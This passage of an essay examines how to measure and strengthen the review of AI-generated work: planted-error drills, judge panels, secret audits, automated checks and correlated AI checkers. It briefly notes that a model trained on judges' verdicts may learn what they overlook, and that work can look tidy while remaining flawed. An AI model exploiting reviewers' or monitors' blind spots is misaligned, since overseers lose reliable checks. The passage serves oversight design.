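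These objections apply much more strongly to using checking time as a release threshold than to using it as a warning sign. Developers have little to gain from making their outputs slower to check, so a rise in checking time on comparable work, with accuracy unchanged, is worth taking seriously. A fall needs further evidence, because it can come from better work, tidier-looking work or careless reviewers. A threshold would be safer if it specified the time needed to reach a given false acceptance rate, so that quick approval of flawed work counted against the developer.

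### Making the figures harder to game

A company can estimate its reviewers' false acceptance rate by planting errors in some outputs and counting how many the reviewers approve. *The CASE Framework* recommends running drills and measuring the quality of approvals, because oversight can otherwise fail unnoticed. A precise estimate requires a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 40, the estimated false acceptance rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 40%.

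Planting errors can change reviewers' behaviour as well. In the sampling example, reviewers would see one natural flaw every two days, so two planted errors a day would make flaws five times as common. This might make them more watchful. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and someone has to remove them before release.

A fixed panel of judges can help compare one model with the next by checking old and new outputs mixed together. The developer shouldn't train on the panel's verdicts, or the model may learn what these judges overlook. The panel also can't represent the ordinary reviewers, who may be more rushed or less experienced, so those reviewers need to be tested separately with planted errors.

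Auditing a random share of approved work without a time limit can reveal what ordinary reviewers miss. Suppose a second team rechecks ten approved outputs a day and spends four hours on each, which requires five full-time people. If they find no flaws in 30 days, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of approved outputs contain flaws this team would recognise. The selection must stay secret until the first review is over, because reviewers may take more care with outputs they know will be rechecked.

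### Reducing the amount people have to read

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes using automatic checks wherever possible and reserving human effort for decisions, "which are rare", instead of spending it on the many individual changes. For example, a person would approve the rule that customer data must stay encrypted, and programs would test every change against it. If 1,000 changes a day involved only 20 such decisions, reviewers could spend an hour on each decision, or 20 hours in total. However, someone or something has to recognise which changes involve a decision. A change that breaks an assumption nobody wrote down would look routine, so no one would review it. Formal verification can prove that software has the properties people state exactly, but it has the same difficulty with everything they leave out.

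Another option is to have AI systems do the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to choose this as computing gets cheaper, and warn that a checker built like the system it checks will share its blind spots. Suppose two AI checkers each catch 80% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%, so with ten flaws a day, one gets through about every two and a half days. If they miss the same flaws, two get through every day, and the second checker makes people more confident without catching anything new. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots make checking much less effective, but don't measure the effect. A company could estimate it by planting errors and counting how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches.

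Catalini and colleagues also recommend designing systems to fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight weakens, and making companies liable for harm. A cautious fallback limits the damage from unchecked work, but the system needs a way to detect when oversight has weakened. Liability gives companies a reason to pay for checks they would otherwise skip. This incentive is weaker when a flaw takes years to appear, because the company may have closed by then, or nobody may be able to trace the harm to one output.
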